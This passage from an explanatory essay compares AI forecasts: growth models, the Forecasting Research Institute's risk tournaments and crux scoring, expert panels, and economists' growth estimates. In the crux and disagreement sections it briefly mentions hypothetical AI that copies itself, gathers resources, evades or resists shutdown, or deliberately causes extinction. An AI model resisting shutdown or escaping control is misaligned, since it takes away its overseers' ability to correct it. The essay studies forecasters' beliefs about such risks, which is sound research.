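GATE also has a fixed list of tasks, while the normal-technology camp expects people to keep finding new ones. This is easier to add. Let AI take over a share c of the remaining human tasks each year, and let new human tasks appear each year at a rate n of the total. The share of tasks that people do then settles at

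n / (n + c).

If c is 10 percent and n is 2 percent, people's share of tasks levels off at about 17 percent instead of falling to zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, those tasks would limit output to six times its starting level, however good AI became. The history of occupations could provide a first estimate of n. The fast-takeover camp would reply that AI that learns as well as people do will take on new tasks as soon as they appear, so n drops to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for strong AGI if it arrives within a decade, and their disagreement with AI 2027 is again over whether it will.

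Institutions may also choose to restrict AI. Courts, for example, could permanently require human judges. In the adoption formula, such a restriction would be a ceiling. If rules kept AI out of 40 percent of the economy, output in the most favourable case would stop at 3.0 times its starting level instead of 4.33. GATE's users can already cap the size of training runs or tax chips, and Epoch AI is considering adding rules that protect occupations such as law in a later version. The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves such choices out of its forecasts, but it could add a separate estimate of how likely governments are to slow AI down.

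A ceiling of 60 percent would be a prediction about politics that someone could check later. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people should keep some decisions for themselves. GATE can't represent this because its planner maximizes only consumption, so every restriction on AI counts as a loss. A modeller could add a second, weighted goal, such as keeping people in charge of important decisions. The optimal plan might then restrict AI even where it works perfectly. Economic data couldn't show what the weight should be. A survey could show how much weight people give to control, but someone could accept the survey and still think those people are wrong. So the models can include this part of the normal-technology view, but measurement can't show whether it is right.

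A refusal to forecast is the hardest part of the slow-diffusion view to express as a parameter setting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no one can foresee or plan for the end of a gradual route to strong AGI. GATE requires a long forecast because its planner decides how much to invest this year by comparing what every possible plan would yield over the following decades. Epoch AI runs the model over 160 years to get reliable results for the first 80. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it already has, and it says it wouldn't confidently extend the trend in task length for thirty years. But it still runs its model into the 2050s and beyond, and treats the results as less reliable the further out they go.

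A modeller might suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor enter very wide ranges. If they think the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 and T anywhere from 2 to 20 years, output in the example would be between 1.11 and 4.33 times its starting level after five years. They could accept that range as a fair statement of their ignorance. A single forecast also requires a probability for each setting. If the four cases are equally likely, the average is about 2.2, and a planner would act on that number. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nothing justifies the equal weights. They could keep the range and choose policies that do well across all of it, which is roughly how they argue for resilience. Even without probabilities, the range could prove wrong, for instance if output rose sixfold in five years.

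## Forecasting experiments that searched for cruxes

A model can show which settings lead to each side's future, but not why people prefer their settings or what would make them change them. To try to find out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who disagreed about the dangers of AI, had them argue for weeks, and asked which events in the next few years would change their minds.

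### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its participants as 89 experts on particular dangers to humanity and 80 superforecasters. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100 from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years.

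| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and pandemics, but the difference was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about AI in the next few years, as the participants in CSET's workshop did three years later, but still disagreed about extinction.

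Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. The institute's next experiment tested this explanation.

### Eleven against eleven

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change each of their views. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for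 the study, recommended many of the people in this "concerned" group.

All participants forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls with opponents, about 35 of which had a moderator. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

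By the end of the project, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news. Participants therefore persuaded each other even less than the change in medians suggests.

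Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own views. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody could yet control an advanced AI's goals. This is only moderate evidence of understanding, because people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, but it makes lack of exposure to the other side's arguments an unlikely cause.

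Opponents in such projects seldom convert each other, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new data, while the 2023 forecasters had mostly each other's comments.

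### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also wanted to know what *would* change participants' minds. An event that would change someone's mind completely is of little use as a crux if it almost certainly won't happen, so they weight the size of the change by the chance of the event in two measures. The *value of information* of a question is how much one person can expect to learn from its answer. The *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once both know the answer.

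To illustrate the second score, suppose a concerned forecaster and a sceptic consider an event that may happen by 2030 and give these invented numbers.

| | Chance of the event | AI risk if it happens | AI risk if it doesn't | AI risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 40% | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For the concerned forecaster, it is 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. The two forecasters are now 19.9 percentage points apart. They will be 25.7 points apart if the event happens and 15.9 if it doesn't.

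To find the expected gap, someone has to choose a single chance for the event, and the two people disagree about that as well. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances by converting them to odds, multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Here the odds are 0.67 and 0.11, so the combined odds are 0.27, which is a chance of about 21 percent. The expected gap is then

0.21 × 25.7 + 0.79 × 15.9 = 18.0 points.

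A question that both forecasters consider relevant, and whose answer moves both in the same direction, would remove less than a tenth of their disagreement. If the event in question happened, their forecasts would move further apart, because the concerned forecaster's would change by more percentage points.

The small reduction in this example comes from the two people's disagreement about how likely the event is. Each person's forecast is already the average of what they would believe if the event happened and if it didn't, weighted by the chance they give it. If they had agreed on that chance, the expected gap between them afterwards would equal the current gap, whatever the chance was. In percentage points, then, a question brings two such people together only to the extent that one of them has misjudged how likely the event is.

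Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Their disagreement is almost entirely about this one parameter, so finding out whether the growth happened would nearly resolve it.

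In the real study, the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in the sceptics' small probabilities. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. But the scale can't remove the limit on how much anyone so confident can expect to change their mind. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1 percent or above, because the average of their future beliefs would then be higher than their present one.

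### The strongest cruxes

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and then picked four for about an hour's work each. Nearly all the questions were about events by 2030. These are the median answers to six of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's AI risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' AI risk if yes / if no |
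|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The computing needed for top results falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Major powers are officially at war with each other for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
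| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The American economy grows 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this question, in its short or long version, would reduce disagreement more than any other. The median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, were 22.7 points apart, and knowing the answer would be expected to reduce that gap by about one point, or 5 percent.

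Most of this convergence would come from testers finding no such abilities by the end of 2030. The concerned group would then have watched years of progress without the danger they expected, and would worry slightly less. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if testers did find such abilities, but considers that very unlikely, so the possibility adds little to the expected change. However, the crux shows that a demonstration would worry the sceptics, whom theoretical arguments hardly moved.

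For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's forecast would fall from 25 to 6 percent if the alignment researchers became much less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecast at all, and one explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Because the two groups would react so differently, resolving this question would be expected to push their forecasts apart. The concerned group was less reluctant to update on the other side's views, and would take some notice of superforecasters.

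Several popular topics in public debate about AI mattered little. Faster American growth, AI-written academic articles and apps, and a law requiring tests before release would not change the median participant's forecast in either group. Explosive growth, above 15 percent a year worldwide at some point before 2070, mattered more. Ten participants said it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Both groups were divided on this, so the disagreement isn't simply a difference in how the two camps read evidence.

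Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question separately. They didn't ask what people would think after five surprising events in a row, so several weak cruxes together might change people's views more than any one of them alone.

### The next thousand years

The two groups disagreed less when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. A participant suggested this survey, which covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and people's ratings of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

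| Median chance that AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not at all in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns may not add up to 100. Going by the bottom row, the chance of severe harm over the thousand years is 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The concerned group expects almost all of the danger to come this century, while the sceptics expect it to be spread over many centuries.

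Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 percent among the concerned and 90 percent among the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never.

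The sceptics' reasons resemble those of Narayanan and Kapoor. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays before organisations adopt existing technology. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of cost or a deliberate decision, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

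The two groups' agreement over 1,000 years partly depends on adding up different harms, so their disagreement may not be only about dates, as it first appears. Two people could disagree about dates while sharing the same model. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, 600 times the median sceptic's 0.02 percent. The sceptics were more worried about a large drop in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4 percent against 2. No one has shown that people can forecast centuries ahead, so the figures are evidence of what the participants believe but tell us little about the year 2800.

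Many of the sceptics were also more worried than that label suggests. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance of it.

### What each group takes for granted

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the participants disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and rarely as theories predict. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans got there.

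Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics found it extraordinary that humans could disappear within a century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants found it extraordinary that humans could go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

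A participant with the alias Teshi described how the estimated risk depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default. If a sceptic lists five things that must all go wrong before humanity dies out, and gives each an even chance, the risk is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 percent. If a concerned participant lists five things that must all go *right* for humanity to survive, also with even chances, survival is about 3 percent likely and the risk is about 97 percent. Both multiply correctly, but they disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special, and that determines which list is the right one to make.

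In principle, one could draw a single tree of possible events containing both lists and ask each person for a probability at every branch. That would turn much of this disagreement into differences in estimates, but people could still disagree about how far to trust the tree. The sceptics doubted such trees because a long theoretical argument can fail in ways nobody listed. Rosenberg and colleagues call their account of worldviews a set of observations. They don't know why people prefer one way of reasoning over another, but they mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

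### How much weight the 2023 study can bear

The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study can show why these people disagreed but not how common either view is. Many cruxes could have ranked differently with a few different participants, although the rankings of the top few were more stable.

The answers also depended on how long people thought. One question asked about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their risk estimate to 37 percent. After an hour with a longer version of the question, the median answer was 17 percent, below the group's estimate without the warning shots. People may also misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants mostly said new policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet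 some lowered their forecasts that same spring because of politicians' attention to AI.

Forecasters have a good record mainly on questions about the next two years. There is little evidence that they are good at the conditional forecasts on which the scores depend. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Some critics reject the probabilities themselves, and CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mainly ignorance, which probability handles poorly.

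No one who wrote *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* is named as a participant, though Eli Lifland commented on the report. The concerned group is a fair stand-in for the fast-takeover camp. The sceptics are a poorer stand-in for the normal-technology camp, because they were willing to estimate the probability of extinction and Narayanan and Kapoor are not. The experiment could only include people who accepted its questions as meaningful. This makes the result more striking in one respect, because even people who shared a method and a scoring rule stayed about 20 points apart.

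### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that could be checked by September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than the other group.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
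| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the people who worried more about AI had the better record on AI capabilities. But both groups erred in the other direction on climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what experts did. Two climate technologies are too few to establish a rule, but Narayanan and Kapoor would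 predict this pattern, in which AI's test scores rise quickly and physical equipment spreads slowly.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that continued the current trend or assumed no change. The institute also found almost no correlation between each person's accuracy and their long-term risk forecasts, so accuracy on questions about 2024 is not yet a reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

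Most forecasts made after 2022 also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon, and most of what they predicted within six months took six to 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and found his own forecasts from then too slow as well.

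### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger group every month. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes this Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy experts and superforecasters. The institute also asks the general public many of the same questions.

The gap between experts and superforecasters has almost disappeared on many of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. One question used a ten-point scale for the importance of technologies, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent.

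Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Without having to be persuaded, the two groups watched the same nine months of progress and moved in the same direction, and the group that had been lower moved further. People behave this way when they disagree about estimates. By 2026 the electricity level was the most common choice in both groups, so the normal-technology view's central comparison describes what many experts expect. Those experts also gave about a one-in-three chance to something bigger.

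The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. The panel's dates are much later than the AI 2027 team's medians of 2030 to 2035, but earlier than anything Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested.

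Superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. Their median forecast for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panel members' estimates of the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

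| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The last row is close to the 2022 median forecasts for the same kind of catastrophe, which were 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts. A difference in how fast people expect AI to improve could therefore produce a gap of about that size. But the panel asked different experts four years later, so the match may be a coincidence. Different expectations about speed also can't explain the much larger gap in 2023, which was about 20 percent against 0.12 percent for a far worse event.

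Experts and superforecasters agreed more about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62 percent chance, and superforecasters a 70 percent chance, that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

### Why people go on disagreeing

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they started with the same *priors*, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Each would treat the other's opinion as evidence, and they would reach the same number. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out the theorem and notes that its assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. When careful people argue for eight weeks and hardly change their estimates, at least one of the theorem's conditions must not hold. The 2023 forecasts contain signs of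 three possible explanations.

Some pairs differed mostly in their priors. Flint, a sceptic, put the risk at 1.1 percent and would raise it to 1.3 if testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Riley, on the concerned side, would go from 30 to 35. The finding would therefore raise their odds by similar proportions, about 20 percent for Flint and 25 for Riley. Flint put the chance of that finding at 1 percent and Riley at 55. By the study's measure, learning whether testers find this would close almost a quarter of their disagreement. The two interpret evidence similarly enough for it to bring them together, but it would take a great deal. Even a finding that multiplied both people's odds by ten would leave Flint at 10 percent and Riley at 81.

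Other differences came from the models people used. The same finding would multiply the median sceptic's odds by ten and leave the median concerned participant's unchanged. Sceptics would learn that AI can be dangerous. Some concerned participants already expected that, and would be reassured that testers had caught the danger in time. More explicit questions, such as how likely testers are to notice a dangerous AI before it acts, might bring out the estimates behind this difference. The refusal to learn from the other side's experts is harder to translate into estimates, because it concerns who counts as a source of evidence.

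People may also have been answering different questions. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that when asked "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who fears AI will imagine it defying a government, while someone who doesn't will imagine a trivial case that meets the wording. Each then gives a sensible forecast for a different event.

Even a survey's organisers can misinterpret its answers. In its first results from the expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. An expert certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 percent if they expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected. Better wording can remove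 this kind of misunderstanding.

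## Economists and AI researchers on how fast AI changes the economy

Many people see the argument over AI and growth as one between economists and AI researchers. *The Great Inflection*, a debate in Asterisk, fits that view, with the economist Matt Clancy taking the cautious side against the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Published forecasts differ widely. Cunningham (2025) collected 14 of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, including estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI, whose GATE model links AI to the world economy.

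| Forecast | Growth | How much work AI does in it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | AI adds 0.07 points a year | About 5% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | AI adds 0.15 points a year | About 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | AI adds 1.5 points a year | Up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18% a year in total | All work within 20 years |
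| GATE (2025) | 30% a year in total by 2035 | Most tasks within 20 years |

Forecasters who expect AI to do most or all work predict far more growth than those who expect it to do a quarter or less. Cunningham concluded that the forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same explanation, that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. If so, the two professions disagree about one estimate, how capable AI will become, and their growth forecasts should converge when they assume the same capabilities.

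### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, published the best-known low estimate that year. He used a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 2 percent of all costs and becomes half as expensive, the economy's productivity rises by about 1 percent, the share times the saving. Acemoglu took four numbers from earlier studies. AI could help with 20 percent of American work tasks. Companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. AI would cut the labour cost of each by 27 percent, and labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of such tasks. Together they give

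0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071,

or a gain of 0.71 percent over the whole decade. This is a gain in *total factor productivity*, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 percent covered tasks that AI learns easily. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains how he separates these from hard tasks. Preparing a tax return is easy to learn because it has a right answer and known steps. Diagnosing a cough is harder because there are many possible causes and it may take weeks to find out whether the doctor was right, so AI can only imitate what the average doctor does. Acemoglu lowered his figure to less than 0.53 percent to account for hard tasks.

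The multiplication is correct, so critics have changed its inputs or added factors it leaves out. AI has improved a great deal since the early experiments. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested people on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by 8 percent. If that continued for a decade, productivity on the affected tasks would rise by 175.1 percent. Multiplying 19.9, 175.1 and 57 percent gives a gain of about 20 percent for the whole economy, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's.

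Better AI accounts for only a small part of that increase. Someone who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for each piece of work, and Acemoglu's formula uses the time saved. Replacing his 27 percent with 64 percent raises his answer from 0.71 to about 1.7 percent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* also drops his 23 percent, which amounts to assuming that companies will automate every task that AI can help with. That change alone multiplies the result by more than four. The two calculations therefore differ at least as much in their assumptions about what companies will do with AI as in their assumptions about how good it gets.

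The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times his figure.

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. For early computers, it would have included cheaper bookkeeping but not video games. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek added in 2023. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives an 18 percent gain. They then assumed that faster innovation adds one percentage point to growth every year. With that extra point, output nearly doubles in 20 years. Without it, output would grow by about 60 percent, so a modest assumption about research matters more over time than the savings on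 existing tasks.

One reason to doubt the extra point is an estimate, cited in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years as new ideas become harder to find. AI would have to make up for that decline before it could speed anything up. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, and he was sceptical of longer forecasts about AI's effect on research. His estimate therefore conflicts with *AI 2027*, in which AI automates research well within those ten years, but it is not evidence about the 2040s.

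### The same AI for everyone

The best test of Cunningham's explanation is a survey that holds AI capabilities fixed. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran such a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked the same questions of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

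Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it beats people at most mental and physical work, shrinks years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A skill counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are. The descriptions covered what AI can do, and respondents also read that laws, habits or technical problems might delay its use.

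Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, then forecast the American economy both according to their overall view and assuming each scenario in turn. These are the main answers, with medians for growth and work.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Yearly growth 2025–2029, overall view | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
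| Yearly growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Middle half of the answers in the row above | 3.0–4.5% | 3.1–10.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work in 2050, if rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% |

Economists and AI experts gave the rapid scenario almost the same chance, which doesn't fit the idea that only AI experts expect powerful AI. The two groups still disagreed about growth when they assumed the same AI progress. For the late 2040s, their overall forecasts of annual growth differed by half a percentage point. Under rapid progress the gap was 1.8 points, with economists forecasting 3.5 percent and AI experts 5.3 percent. An economy doubles in 20 years at the lower rate and in 13 at the higher one.

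A second group, drawn from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, answered a shorter version in February 2026. Its economists and AI experts both expected growth of 3.0 percent in the late 2040s overall. If progress was rapid, the economists expected 4.0 percent, the AI experts 6.0 percent, and the panel's 51 computer scientists 5.5 percent.

The professions differ in their causal models, by the test that Cunningham's explanation implies. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030. Someone forecasting the late 2040s still has to imagine 15 more years of progress. An AI expert who expects superintelligence in 2035 and an economist who expects AI to level off could both accept the rapid scenario, yet make different forecasts only because they disagree about AI's abilities after 2030. The forecasts for 2025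 to 2029 avoid this problem, but if AI reaches the rapid level only at the end of 2030, it has had no time to change the economy in those years. A better survey would also describe AI's abilities in 2045.

No group's median came near the 18 or 30 percent growth in the table of published forecasts. The rapid scenario resembles the strong AGI described in the 2025 joint statement. Narayanan and Kapoor signed the statement, agreeing that their view would have failed if someone built and deployed such AI within a decade. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist still predicted growth like that of the 1990s. Part of the difference is that the joint statement specified that the AI was deployed, while the survey let respondents assume that companies would use it slowly.

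### Splitting the disagreement

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement between individuals is about AI and how much is about its effects. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

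The last column is calculated from the others. For A, it is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. If B also gave rapid progress a 40 percent chance, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent, closing about two thirds of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from their different growth figures. Karger and colleagues split the disagreement using variances, a standard measure of spread, so that the method works for any number of people. By their method, 77 percent of this pair's disagreement is about AI progress and 23 percent is about its economic effects.

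Almost all of the disagreement among the economists was about AI's economic effects. For economic growth from 2025 to 2029, 98 percent of their disagreement came from different forecasts for the same scenario and 2 percent from different views about which scenario would happen. The results were similar for jobs and inequality, and for AI experts.

Economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. But on average they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising the chance from 6.7 to 20 percent raises a growth forecast by 0.13 points. For someone who expects 30 percent growth with rapid AI progress and 2 percent without it, the same change raises the forecast by 3.7 points. Disagreement about AI capability therefore matters more among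 people who already expect it to have large effects on growth. Cunningham's list included forecasters who expect enormous effects, while the survey's respondents mostly didn't, so both findings can be right about the people they cover.

Part of the 98 percent may still come from disagreement about AI. Of two people who both accept rapid progress, one might picture AI just past the threshold and the other AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but found from the written explanations that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

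Economists also disagreed with one another less than they doubted their own forecasts. Nearly 80 percent of the total spread in their growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 came from the range each economist gave around their own best guess. The median economist thought that if AI progressed rapidly, growth in the late 2040s could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent.

### Why powerful AI might bring modest growth

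The economists gave written reasons for expecting impressive AI but ordinary growth, which the Forecasting Research Institute groups in its summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Many cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Some expected spending on chips and data centres to come well before the gains. Other reasons were that power plants take years to build, and that an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars would slow growth regardless of AI. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, since none ever has.

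The fifth of people with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all this. Some of them thought that American GDP might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

Most of the economists' reasons resemble those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue from electrification. Those who expect the most growth rely on automated research, as AI 2027 does. The survey therefore found something like the two camps within each group. The dispute is over how much improvements in AI would speed up change outside AI companies, which the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree about.

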